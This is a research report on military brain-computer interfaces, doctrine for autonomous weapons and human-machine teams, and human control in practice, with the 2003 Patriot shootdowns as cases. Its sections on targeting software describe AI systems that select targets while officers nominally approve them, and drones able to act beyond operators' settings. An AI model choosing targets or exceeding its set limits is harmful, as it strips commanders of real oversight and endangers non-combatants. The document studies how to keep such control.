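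The US Air Force is now funding a test of brain monitoring with Neurable, a company that sells headphones with fabric EEG sensors for about $500. The official record, SBIR's *PRISM (Persistent Readiness Insight & Sensing for Mission optimization)* (2025), lists a $1,200,553 award running from June 2025 to February 2027. Neurable is to develop software that tracks attention, stress, mental workload, fatigue and reaction time, and looks for signs of mild brain injury. Air Force special operations troops and an air support group would wear a version built into hearing protection on duty and the consumer headphones off duty.

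Marine Corps Times reported in January 2026 that the study will compare brain signals with performance under different conditions, for instance by testing memory with and without sleep deprivation. Neurable hopes that alerts during the day will then teach people to adjust their behaviour and brain activity. This will work only if the software recognises a drop in performance and the alert helps the person recover from it. The consumer product suggests a "Brain Break", which is sensible in an office but often impossible on a mission. The award record sets no target for false alarms and describes no comparison group working without the alerts. It also proposes to give the information to commanders, which raises the question of who should own it.

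Earlier tests were somewhat encouraging. Neurable says that Air Force tests found no significant difference between its dry sensors and a laboratory system with wet electrodes on certain signal features. *Real-Time Brain Health Monitoring During Blast Overpressure Using EEG Integrated Hearing Protection*, by Howell-Munson, Piper and colleagues, reports that slow brain rhythms strengthened in people exposed to blasts, peaking 10 to 15 minutes after exposure. Both accounts come from Neurable. A change in brain rhythms may be a useful warning of injury, but it does not by itself show that a soldier is performing worse.

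### From laboratory tasks to combat

Proponents make their strongest case for brain stimulation with sleep loss. A sleep-deprived soldier performs below normal, so a device need only restore the lost performance. Nelson and colleagues point to earlier work in which scalp stimulation preserved vigilance for about six hours and worked "twice as well and three times as long as caffeine". *Cervical transcutaneous vagal nerve stimulation (ctVNS) improves human cognitive performance* (McIntire, McKinley and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 40 people were kept awake for 34 hours. The 20 who received real stimulation of the vagus nerve were more alert, handled several tasks better and felt less tired than the 20 who received a sham. The treatment took only a few minutes in the evening, and the benefit was greatest between four and seven the next morning.

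Dutch researchers followed up that result with soldiers from special operations and support units. Bottenheft, Fonken and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of cervical transcutaneous Vagus Nerve Stimulation (ctVNS) on military cognitive performance*, stimulated 19 men at seven in the evening, gave 15 others sham stimulation, and tested them all every three hours until morning. Both groups got worse overnight at sustained attention, multitasking and stopping an action, so the tests were sensitive enough to detect the effects of sleep loss. Stimulation did not reduce the decline in any of these abilities.

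At dawn the soldiers also fought a simulated close-quarters battle, walking through a large hall with headsets and replica weapons while researchers scored 13 actions as right or wrong. Stimulation made no difference there either. This is better evidence of how soldiers perform than a desktop test, though the study tested a single dose in a small group. The current may again have been too strong. The two Dutch teams belonged to the same research organisation, shared several members and used higher settings than the Americans, so their negative results could have a common cause.

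The positive results have a similar weakness because much of the military case for both methods depends on one group. McKinley and McIntire worked on both the scalp stimulation study and the Air Force's vagus nerve trials. No independent military trial of either method has yet reproduced the group's large effects.

Field trials are starting to appear. In *The effect of transcutaneous auricular vagus nerve stimulation on vigilance*, Passi, Närväinen and colleagues (2026) tested ear stimulators on a Finnish border guard course, where 48 conscripts stayed awake for a night and marched around their barracks. The conscripts also took shooting tests before and after, a rare measure of a military skill, but the article does not report their scores.

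## Can a brain interface control machines better than hands and voice?

Healthy people still control machines better with their hands and voices than with any brain interface that works from outside the skull. Implants have come much closer. Some people with paralysis now use them to select targets on a screen about as fast as able-bodied people do with a mouse, and one man with an implant braked faster in a driving simulator than most able-bodied volunteers. A faster link shortens the time needed to send a decision, but not the time a person needs to make it.

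Scholl and colleagues argue that military BCIs could escape the "limited bandwidth exemplified by human speech or sequential button presses". Bandwidth here is how much information a person can send each second, which researchers can measure.

### How much information a choice carries

The usual unit is the bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely options. If a user picks one of N commands and the computer identifies the right one with probability P, each selection carries B bits:

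B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

The first term is the value of a perfect choice. The other two are negative and subtract the uncertainty that errors leave behind. If the computer does no better than guessing, they cancel the first term and B is zero. With four commands and 90 per cent accuracy, the calculation is:

1. A perfect choice among four commands carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
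2. The second term is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9, or about −0.14.
3. The third term is 0.1 × log₂ (0.1/3), or about −0.49.
4. The sum is about 1.37 bits. At one choice every two seconds, the user sends about 0.69 bits per second.

The formula assumes that all commands are equally likely and that errors are spread evenly across the wrong commands. It also doesn't account for how much harm an error does. At this speed the machine receives a wrong command every 20 seconds on average, which would be dangerous if it were an armed vehicle, though tolerable when moving a cursor.

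The designer could require two matching choices before the machine acts. If errors are independent, this would cut wrong commands from one in ten to about one in 240. Each command would then take about five seconds on average, because roughly a fifth of the pairs would not match.

### Implants, mice and speech

In 2017 three people with paralysis who tested implants at Stanford reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. In October 2026 SecurityLab, a Russian technology site, reported that a participant in Neuralink's trials had reached 11.32 bits per second. Able-bodied people using a mouse reach 8 to 10 bits per second, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

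Neuralink measures its interface's performance with Webgrid, a game in which the player clicks on target squares in a grid. The more squares the grid has, the more bits each correct click carries. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* describes a version with 30 rows and 30 columns, where each correct click carries almost 10 bits. On that grid, the record of 11.32 bits per second is only slightly more than one correct click a second. A pilot choosing among four uncrewed aircraft would convey at most 2 bits with each click, so the record does not mean that an implant user could give a pilot's orders at 11 bits per second. ElonX also gives 17.1 bits per second as the best score at Neuralink itself, set on a larger grid, presumably by an employee using a mouse.

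Less frequent calibration may be the more practical advance. Signals from individual neurons drift, so a decoder gradually loses accuracy. Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings to find stable patterns. Some users then needed about ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day.

With a speech implant, the user tries to speak, electrodes record the brain activity that would have moved the mouth and throat, and software turns it into words. Researchers report speed in words per minute because bits are a poor measure when some words are much more likely than others.

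| Method | User and task | Speed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | Healthy speaker | Roughly 150 words a minute | Few |
| Ordinary typing | Healthy typist | Roughly 40 words a minute | Few |
| Stanford speech implant, 2023 | Person with ALS, the main form of motor neurone disease | 62 words a minute | 23.8% of words |
| Neuralink speech implant, 2026 | Person with ALS, first week of use | 75 words a minute | 5.8% of words |
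| BrainGate typing implant, 2026 | Person with paralysis, attempted finger movements | 22 words a minute | Not comparable |

The Stanford figures come from the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), and the Neuralink speech figures come from *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网). The typing result comes from Live in the Future, which also reports that a second BrainGate participant, who could not speak at all, typed at less than half that speed.

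Neuralink has not said whether its participant was copying set sentences or speaking freely, which can make a large difference to the error rate. At 5.8 per cent, a ten-word order would contain at least one wrong word about 45 per cent of the time if the errors were independent. A team at the University of California, Davis, has achieved better accuracy. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man who uses his implant every day and works full time. Huxiu reports that he used it at home for 19 months, for more than 3,800 hours and 180,000 sentences.

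These results matter a great deal to people who have lost the ability to speak, but a healthy soldier who tries to speak produces speech that a microphone can pick up.

The implant maker Paradromics reports a much higher figure. Its implant passed 200 bits per second on a preclinical benchmark, according to *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2026). Perkins and colleagues estimate that electrodes on the brain's surface manage about 10 bits per second and electrodes in a blood vessel about 1. Paradromics gives a total delay of 56 milliseconds at the highest rate. The benchmark measures how much information can pass through the hardware, so it is good evidence that the implant need not be the bottleneck, but not that a person can make decisions at that rate. The company's first human participant, a woman with motor neurone disease, has used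 the implant for speech, and Paradromics (2026) says she spoke to her grandchildren by phone.

### An implant against a mouse and a joystick

*Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (Zou, Gamez and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison with working hands. This driving study tested one man with paralysis in all four limbs against 20 able-bodied people of similar age. He had used electrodes in two regions of his cortex for years, and he braked by attempting to click with a finger he could not move.

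In the simplest test, everyone clicked as soon as they saw a target appear on a black screen. The man took 137 milliseconds on average, significantly faster than the group with a mouse, probably because the decoder detected his intention before a healthy finger could have finished pressing a button. But the decoder also produced more false alarms, and his accuracy, 91 per cent, was significantly lower than the group's.

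In the second test, a simulated car drove itself through a town and the participants only had to brake for obstacles. The man with the implant took 290 milliseconds to brake, significantly faster than 18 of the 20 others, with no significant difference in accuracy. This is an advantage for the implant, although the researchers had chosen his best finger from six attempted hand movements and he did more runs than anyone else.

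The same result also suggests a limit to how much a brain interface can help people keep pace with machines. The man's reaction time doubled between the two tests, even though the implant and the finger were the same in both. He probably spent most of the extra time recognising the obstacle, which no brain link can do for him. An officer deciding whether a vehicle is hostile may need seconds or minutes, and even the 50-millisecond interface that DARPA wanted from N3 would save only a small part of that time.

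The third test compared the implant with a thumbstick. All participants drove a simulated car through traffic for about 20 minutes. The man drove by imagining movements of his right thumb and left index finger, while the others used a thumbstick and a button. The score was the share of the route completed, multiplied by 0.8 for each collision and by 0.9 for each lane deviation or missed red light. The man averaged 0.924 and the others 0.823.

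He did better than the group as a whole, but in individual comparisons he significantly outscored only one of the 20. He drove ten times, while they drove twice after 15 minutes of practice. A thumbstick is also an unfamiliar way to drive a car, and the simulated car never exceeded 5 miles an hour. The result suggests that the brain interface works about as well as a joystick on a slow task, which is still remarkable for someone who cannot move his hands.

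The man also drove a real Ford in Michigan from a laboratory in California, at up to 4 miles an hour with a safety driver on board. The average delay between his command and the movement he saw on video was 1.3 seconds at one test site and 0.75 seconds at another, compared with 0.2 seconds in the simulator. Most of the delay therefore came from the connection, the video and the car, so an operator with a joystick would have waited nearly as long.

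### Robot dogs and drones

Military demonstrations have mostly used EEG. The best documented took place near Canberra on 11 May 2022, when two Australian soldiers directed a four-legged robot made by Ghost Robotics. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Brain waves control robot dog's moves* (2022), Sergeant Damian Robinson wore an augmented-reality headset that showed six white squares flickering at different rates, each representing a place on the ground. Sensors on the back of his head detected which square he was concentrating on, and the robot walked to that place.

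He had practised in eight two-hour sessions. The system left his hands free for a weapon, but it needed his eyes. "You do need to focus on that flicker," he said. This could be a serious drawback for a soldier who also has to watch a street.

*Noninvasive Sensors for Brain−Machine Interfaces Based on Micropatterned Epitaxial Graphene* (Faisal, Do and colleagues, 2023) reports an average accuracy of 94 per cent with six commands, or about 2.1 bits per choice. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023) says that a user can choose one of nine commands within two seconds. If choosing among six takes equally long, the user sends about 1.1 bits per second, roughly a tenth of what a person sends with a mouse. The two seconds do not include the time the robot takes to walk.

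The sensors are an advance in their own right because they work through short hair without the gel that laboratories use. Signal quality still varied widely with each sensor's position and the pressure on it, though the best sensors came close to the quality of a gel sensor. Faisal and colleagues think a specially fitted helmet would help.

StatNano (2023) describes a second Army test, in which the operator played a section commander and directed soldiers and the robot through a simulated clearance of several buildings. The robot went in first. FLEET, an Australian research centre, reports up to 97 per cent accuracy when the software also uses the brain's response to noticing an error. This response could let the system cancel a wrong command before the robot has gone far.

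Drones are a harder test for brain interfaces. A Chinese military researcher reportedly steered a drone or robot by EEG, but a CSET reviewer called brain-controlled drones gimmicks, and the delay between commands supports that view. If the pilot can send one command every two seconds, a drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 20 metres between commands. EEG might be adequate for choosing a destination if the drone can fly there by itself, but it would probably be too slow for steering around a tree.

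Implants allow finer control. In *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (2025), Willsey, Shah and colleagues decoded finger movements so that a person with paralysis could fly a quadcopter in a computer game. Like DARPA's earlier simulated flight, this required brain surgery and used no real aircraft.

### When software finishes the movement

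The robot dog performed well on so little information because it could walk without help. In shared control, software goes further by inferring what the user wants and completing some or all of the movement.

In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee and colleagues (2025) at UCLA tested two such "copilots" with EEG in three healthy people and one man paralysed from the waist down. One copilot helped them move a cursor to targets by inferring the goal from the movement so far. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the average rate of reaching targets rose 2.1-fold for the healthy participants and 3.9-fold for the paralysed man.

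The other copilot helped them pick up blocks with a robotic arm and place them on crosses. It worked as follows:

1. A decoder turned the participant's EEG into an estimate of the direction and speed they wanted.
2. A camera and an image-recognition model located the blocks and crosses on the table.
3. The participant steered the arm towards a block.
4. Once the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of the block's centre, the software picked the block up. It placed the block in the same way when the arm came close to a cross.

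Without the copilot, the participant had to hold the arm over the right spot. The supplementary data give the number of successful attempts at moving one block:

| Participant | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Man paralysed from the waist down | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First healthy participant | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second healthy participant | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third healthy participant | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

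The improvement is large and appears in all four participants. In a longer task with four blocks, where participants could correct their mistakes, the review reports that the paralysed man succeeded 93 per cent of the time, which is consistent with 26 of 28 blocks. A healthy hand would need a few seconds for the four blocks, but UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that he needed about six and a half minutes.

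The man could perform better without his brain sending more information. Choosing one of four blocks and one of four crosses takes at most 4 bits, so arranging four blocks takes at most 16. Over six and a half minutes, that is about 0.04 bits per second. The software supplied the exact position of the block, the descent and the grip. A more capable copilot could raise the success rate further while the person contributed even less.

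Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), says the copilot helps "without taking control away from the user". That is a fair description of moving blocks on a table, where the blocks were at least 12 centimetres apart and the man could steer away or try again. But in one early trial the arm picked up the wrong block, and it could not pick up anything the camera had failed to recognise.

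The same design would be far more troubling if the blocks were vehicles and the action were an attack. An operator might steer towards a group of vehicles and the software might select one of them. To an observer, this would look like a successful brain command, and it would be hard to say who should answer for a mistake. Testers could feed the system random signals instead of EEG and count how often it still "succeeds". They could also ask the operator to choose a target that the software rates as unlikely. If the operator usually fails, the software is choosing the target.

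Lee and colleagues also tried the method for one day on two other people with paraplegia but did not get usable signals from their attempted leg movements. The published gains therefore apply to people whose EEG was already good enough to decode.

Some systems use brain signals for even less. In *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026), 18 healthy people used a robotic arm for tasks such as opening a drawer and operating an oven. An eye tracker identified the object, and the user imagined a movement to trigger an action such as "Place" or "Use". Participants rated the system as easy to use. A soldier with a free finger could trigger the same actions with a button instead of EEG.

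### Where a brain link could still help

A BCI is most useful to a healthy soldier when both hands are busy and speaking is impractical, for example because of noise or the need for silence. The soldier should also have only a few options, several seconds to choose, and an easy way to reverse a mistake. Sending a robot to look around a corner meets these conditions, but firing a weapon does not.

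A brain link has to compete with simpler devices. Eye trackers can select an object, and wristbands can detect muscle signals from small finger movements. Mantellassi and Madziwa note that Meta already sells glasses controlled by such a wristband. A soldier gripping a rifle might still be able to move one finger slightly, and the signal from the wrist does not have to pass through the skull.

The case for a brain interface is much stronger for soldiers who have lost the use of their hands or voices. Their alternative may be selecting one letter at a time with an eye tracker, and an implant slower than a healthy hand can still let them talk to their families or return to work.

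## What does human-machine teaming doctrine require of the human?

US policy requires people to exercise judgment over the use of force, but they can do so when they launch a weapon and need not approve each target. Neither Britain nor China rules out weapons that choose their own targets, while the Red Cross wants to ban those that attack people. None of these positions sets a minimum time for a person to review a target. The human-machine teams involved do not use brain interfaces.

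### Who does what in the teams

The US Air Force is developing "collaborative combat aircraft", uncrewed jets that accompany a crewed fighter and carry out tasks its pilot assigns. Two competing designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. The Army's first human-machine platoon was due in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Army commanders want robots rather than soldiers to make first contact with the enemy.

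China is also working on pairing crewed and uncrewed aircraft. In November 2025 its air force released footage of a GJ-11, an uncrewed attack aircraft, flying beside a crewed J-20 fighter. The footage shows that the two can fly in formation, but not whether the fighter's crew was giving the GJ-11 orders or who would have to approve an attack.

The Pentagon is still building the organisation that will run much of this. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring US drone operations together (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each of the services will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, the Pentagon was still setting deadlines to firm up the command (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets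 near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Smaller weapons already in use are better evidence of which tasks people keep. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes several. Most are loitering munitions, drones that can circle an area before diving onto a target.

| Weapon | What the machine can do | What the person does |
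|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600, earlier versions (US) | Pursue a chosen target if the link fails | Flies it until the final dive |
| Altius 600 and 700 (US) | Recognise and track targets, and coordinate with other drones | Decides whether to attack or abort |
| Drones in Operation Spiderweb (Ukraine, June 2025) | Adjust course without a signal, prioritise targets and detonate | Selects the final target groups on a screen |
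| V2U (Russia, 2025) | Reportedly find, select and attack targets | Launches it |

Anduril has marketed the Altius as a weapon with an operator "on the loop", who can intervene. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on every attack, which puts the operator in the loop. The drone can apparently do more on its own than its users allow. An armed force could therefore reduce the operator's role by changing settings and procedures, without buying a new weapon. US commanders would need senior approval for such a change.

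### Software that proposes targets

Decision-support systems have been used heavily in 2026. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the defence analyst Bryan Clark says the Pentagon used many of them to plan strikes in the war in Iran. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites reports that US forces used Anthropic's AI model Claude through the Maven Smart System, a military platform for analysing intelligence and planning operations.

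With such a system, a person keeps the formal decision, but the software does much of the work leading up to it. It may combine sensor data, rank possible targets and suggest how to strike them. An officer who chooses a target from the software's list has probably never seen the candidates it left out.

The US rules on autonomous weapons fit this arrangement poorly. They cover a weapon that points out targets to its operator, but they exclude systems that "are not weapon systems", so they may not cover planning software, which has no warhead. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. That definition would need a limit, because it could include ordinary maps and intelligence databases. But the argument is right that the important choices occur in the targeting software. If the software picks the target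 and an officer accepts it within seconds, the missile's own degree of autonomy hardly matters.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" to weapons whether the human is in, on or out of the loop.

The required human judgment can come well before the attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, including how, when, where and why to use it. The weapon can then operate by itself, and nobody has to look at the individual vehicle it eventually hits.

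The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. This is reasonable because a ship's gun may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while an aircraft searching for vehicles may have an hour, and a single rule would suit one of them badly. But the vagueness also means that an outsider can hardly ever show that a weapon violates the directive.

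Other requirements are more concrete:

- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off.
- The weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator.
- If it cannot do so, it must end the attack or ask the operator for further input.
- The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment.

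To have meaningful control over a use of force, a person needs information, time, authority and means. The directive covers information through the controls, authority through the chain of command, and means partly through the off switch. It doesn't guarantee the operator any minimum time to think. The period it mentions only limits how long the weapon may go on attacking.

Suppose one of the pilot's four uncrewed aircraft loses its radio link while searching for air-defence vehicles. If the Pentagon had approved it only as a semi-autonomous weapon, it could attack a vehicle the pilot had already selected but could not choose a new one. Approval as an autonomous weapon would allow it to select and attack a vehicle within the permitted area and time. Once it could no longer stay within those limits, it would have to stop, because it could not ask the pilot for input.

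The boundary between the two types is not always clear. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class such as all tanks of one model. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a swarm of drones is sent after a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area and attack tanks one by one, the directive does not settle whether they are still carrying out the operator's choice or selecting targets themselves.

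### The senior review and its exceptions

Autonomous weapons that fall outside the exceptions need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before US forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, mission or targets requires a new review.

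Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only equipment and an operator supervises them;
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, under the same conditions on targets and supervision;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming.

The third exception matters for teams because it could cover a supervised uncrewed aircraft that shoots down missiles aimed at itself, but not one that seeks out and attacks ground vehicles on its own. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report these waivers, in a provision reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*.

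This process is more demanding than the vague standard of judgment, because named officials must record their approval. It is also hard to check from outside. In 2023 the Pentagon declined to say which weapons had gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, but it also found no direct official denial.

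The offices involved in the process have also been short of staff and money. Weapons that use AI must comply with the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI, but 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, according to a GAO report described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The office in charge of the plan had filled three of its ten posts in February. The administration proposed a two-thirds budget cut for the Pentagon's independent testing office, which oversees realistic trials of these weapons.

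### Has the 2023 text changed?

The 2023 version made few basic changes to the original policy of 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another revision within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public one. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, so legislators could know of a revision before the public does.

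The memorandum leaves it unclear what the revision will contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI and criticizes earlier administrations for imposing "undue bureaucracy", so the revision could shorten the review. But it also says that commanders remain accountable and that military AI must be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The revision could therefore also strengthen the requirement that operators be able to intervene.

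Some members of Congress want to write the standard into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and spell out more of what it involves. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that systems would have to let humans supervise them, intervene or end an attack, and return to manual control as a fail-safe. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each target selection.

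Read strictly, those requirements would make it hard to approve a weapon that attacks after losing contact with its operator. But the same draft directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy, so the committee may have intended a looser reading. The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion, and when Liang wrote, neither text had a clear path to becoming law.

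### British, Chinese and Red Cross positions

In 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be real-time supervision or limits that someone sets before launch. British ministers have said that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. Because limits set in advance can count as human involvement, this promise excludes less than it seems to. In practice, the British and American standards are close.

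China described two categories in a paper for the UN talks in the same year. "Unacceptable" autonomous weapons have five features:

1. They are lethal.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control during the whole mission.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
4. They kill regardless of conditions, situations or targets.
5. They learn by themselves and expand their abilities beyond what people expect.

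If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, almost no weapons qualify. No armed force has much use for a weapon that kills without regard to its target, since it could kill that force's own troops. China could support a ban on such weapons without giving up any it is likely to want.

The Chinese paper is stricter about "acceptable" weapons. They must stay under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. A weapon that attacks only a defined type of target but that nobody can recall fits neither category, and the paper does not say how to treat it.

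In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed new binding rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would ban those whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those designed or used to attack people. They would allow others only where civilians are absent, with limits on the type of target and the area, duration and scale of use. A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and switch it off in time.

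| Position | Who selects the target? | Who approves the attack? | Who can stop it? | Minimum time for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A person or the weapon | A commander or operator, at the latest on deployment | The operator, if the weapon is supervised | None |
| Britain | A person or the weapon | A person, during the attack or through limits set earlier | Depends on the context | None |
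| China, "acceptable" weapons | A person or the weapon | Not specified | A person, at any time | None |
| Red Cross | A person; the weapon only for certain objects | The user, within strict limits | A supervisor | No figure, but enough to intervene |

The positions differ on the Israeli Harpy, a drone in use since the early 1990s that finds and destroys radar transmitters without an operator choosing the specific target. Under the US directive, it could enter service only after senior review. British policy could accept it if limits on its search counted as sufficient human involvement. It would not meet China's definition of an unacceptable weapon, because it attacks only radars. The Red Cross could accept radars as targets, but would also require that no civilians be present and that a supervisor be able to call the drone off.

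The largest difference between the Red Cross and the three governments is that the Red Cross would ban the drone outright if it targeted soldiers instead of radars, while the governments' positions would not.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

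The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might "prove critical for our national defense" but that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them. The government's position, which the June memorandum later made general policy, is that no company should be able to block or disable an AI system on which US forces depend. The dispute was therefore about who decides when a model is ready. The Pentagon has a fair point that a commander cannot rely on a tool that its maker might withdraw. But Anthropic knows its model's weaknesses better than most buyers, and testing under the directive presupposes that someone can reject a system.

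On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then had the company designated a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. A district court in California granted it a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but the federal appeals court in Washington denied its request for a stay on 8 April. At a hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges seemed doubtful about the company's case (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). In late August a judge blocked the blacklisting, and Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The Washington case, which concerned a designation under a different law, was still open.

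The Congressional Research Service noted in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other leading model, in an autonomous weapon. The reported uses were in planning and intelligence. Anthropic's refusal therefore concerned a future weapon. Its two limits did not cover the planning of real operations, for which people were already using Claude.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 the UN set a goal of reaching a binding agreement by 2026. The convention's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, was the obvious occasion to begin negotiating one.

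More than 100 states wanted a new law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The talks ended without a mandate for a treaty.

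The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. The Guardian's account emphasizes Russia's objections, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blame both Russia and the United States.

The outcome lets the talks continue, but every state keeps its veto, including over what a human operator must do. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. Such a treaty might discourage countries that refused to join from using these weapons, but it would not bind them. The United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the mine ban.

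## Do humans in these teams keep meaningful control in practice?

People in these teams usually keep the formal power to approve or stop an attack, but they often lack the time or information to use it well. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries under human supervision shot down two friendly aircraft. In experiments, people reject much of the wrong advice software gives them, but they are under far less pressure than in combat.

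In more detail, the four conditions for meaningful control are:

- *Information*: the person can see what the machine has found and check it against another source.
- *Time*: the person can make that check before the attack.
- *Authority*: the person may refuse, and superiors accept refusals.
- *Means*: the person has a working way to stop the machine and understands what it will do.

All four have to hold at once, because a stop button does not help an operator who has no reason to think the target is wrong.

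### The Patriot deaths of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a US Army Patriot battery fired on it, killing both men on board. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew's radar screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

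Almost all their information was faulty or missing. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft did not answer the encrypted radio signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had lost power without warning its crew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

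The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence but did not require it, so they had the authority to wait. But the Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If they had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

In the second shootdown, commanders tried to keep control of launches, but their method failed. Hawley (2017), a psychologist with more than 35 years' experience in Army air defence, explains in *Patriot Wars* that after the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before each launch. They put the launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but in automatic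 mode the order allowed the system to fire. The Patriot missile searched for its target, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

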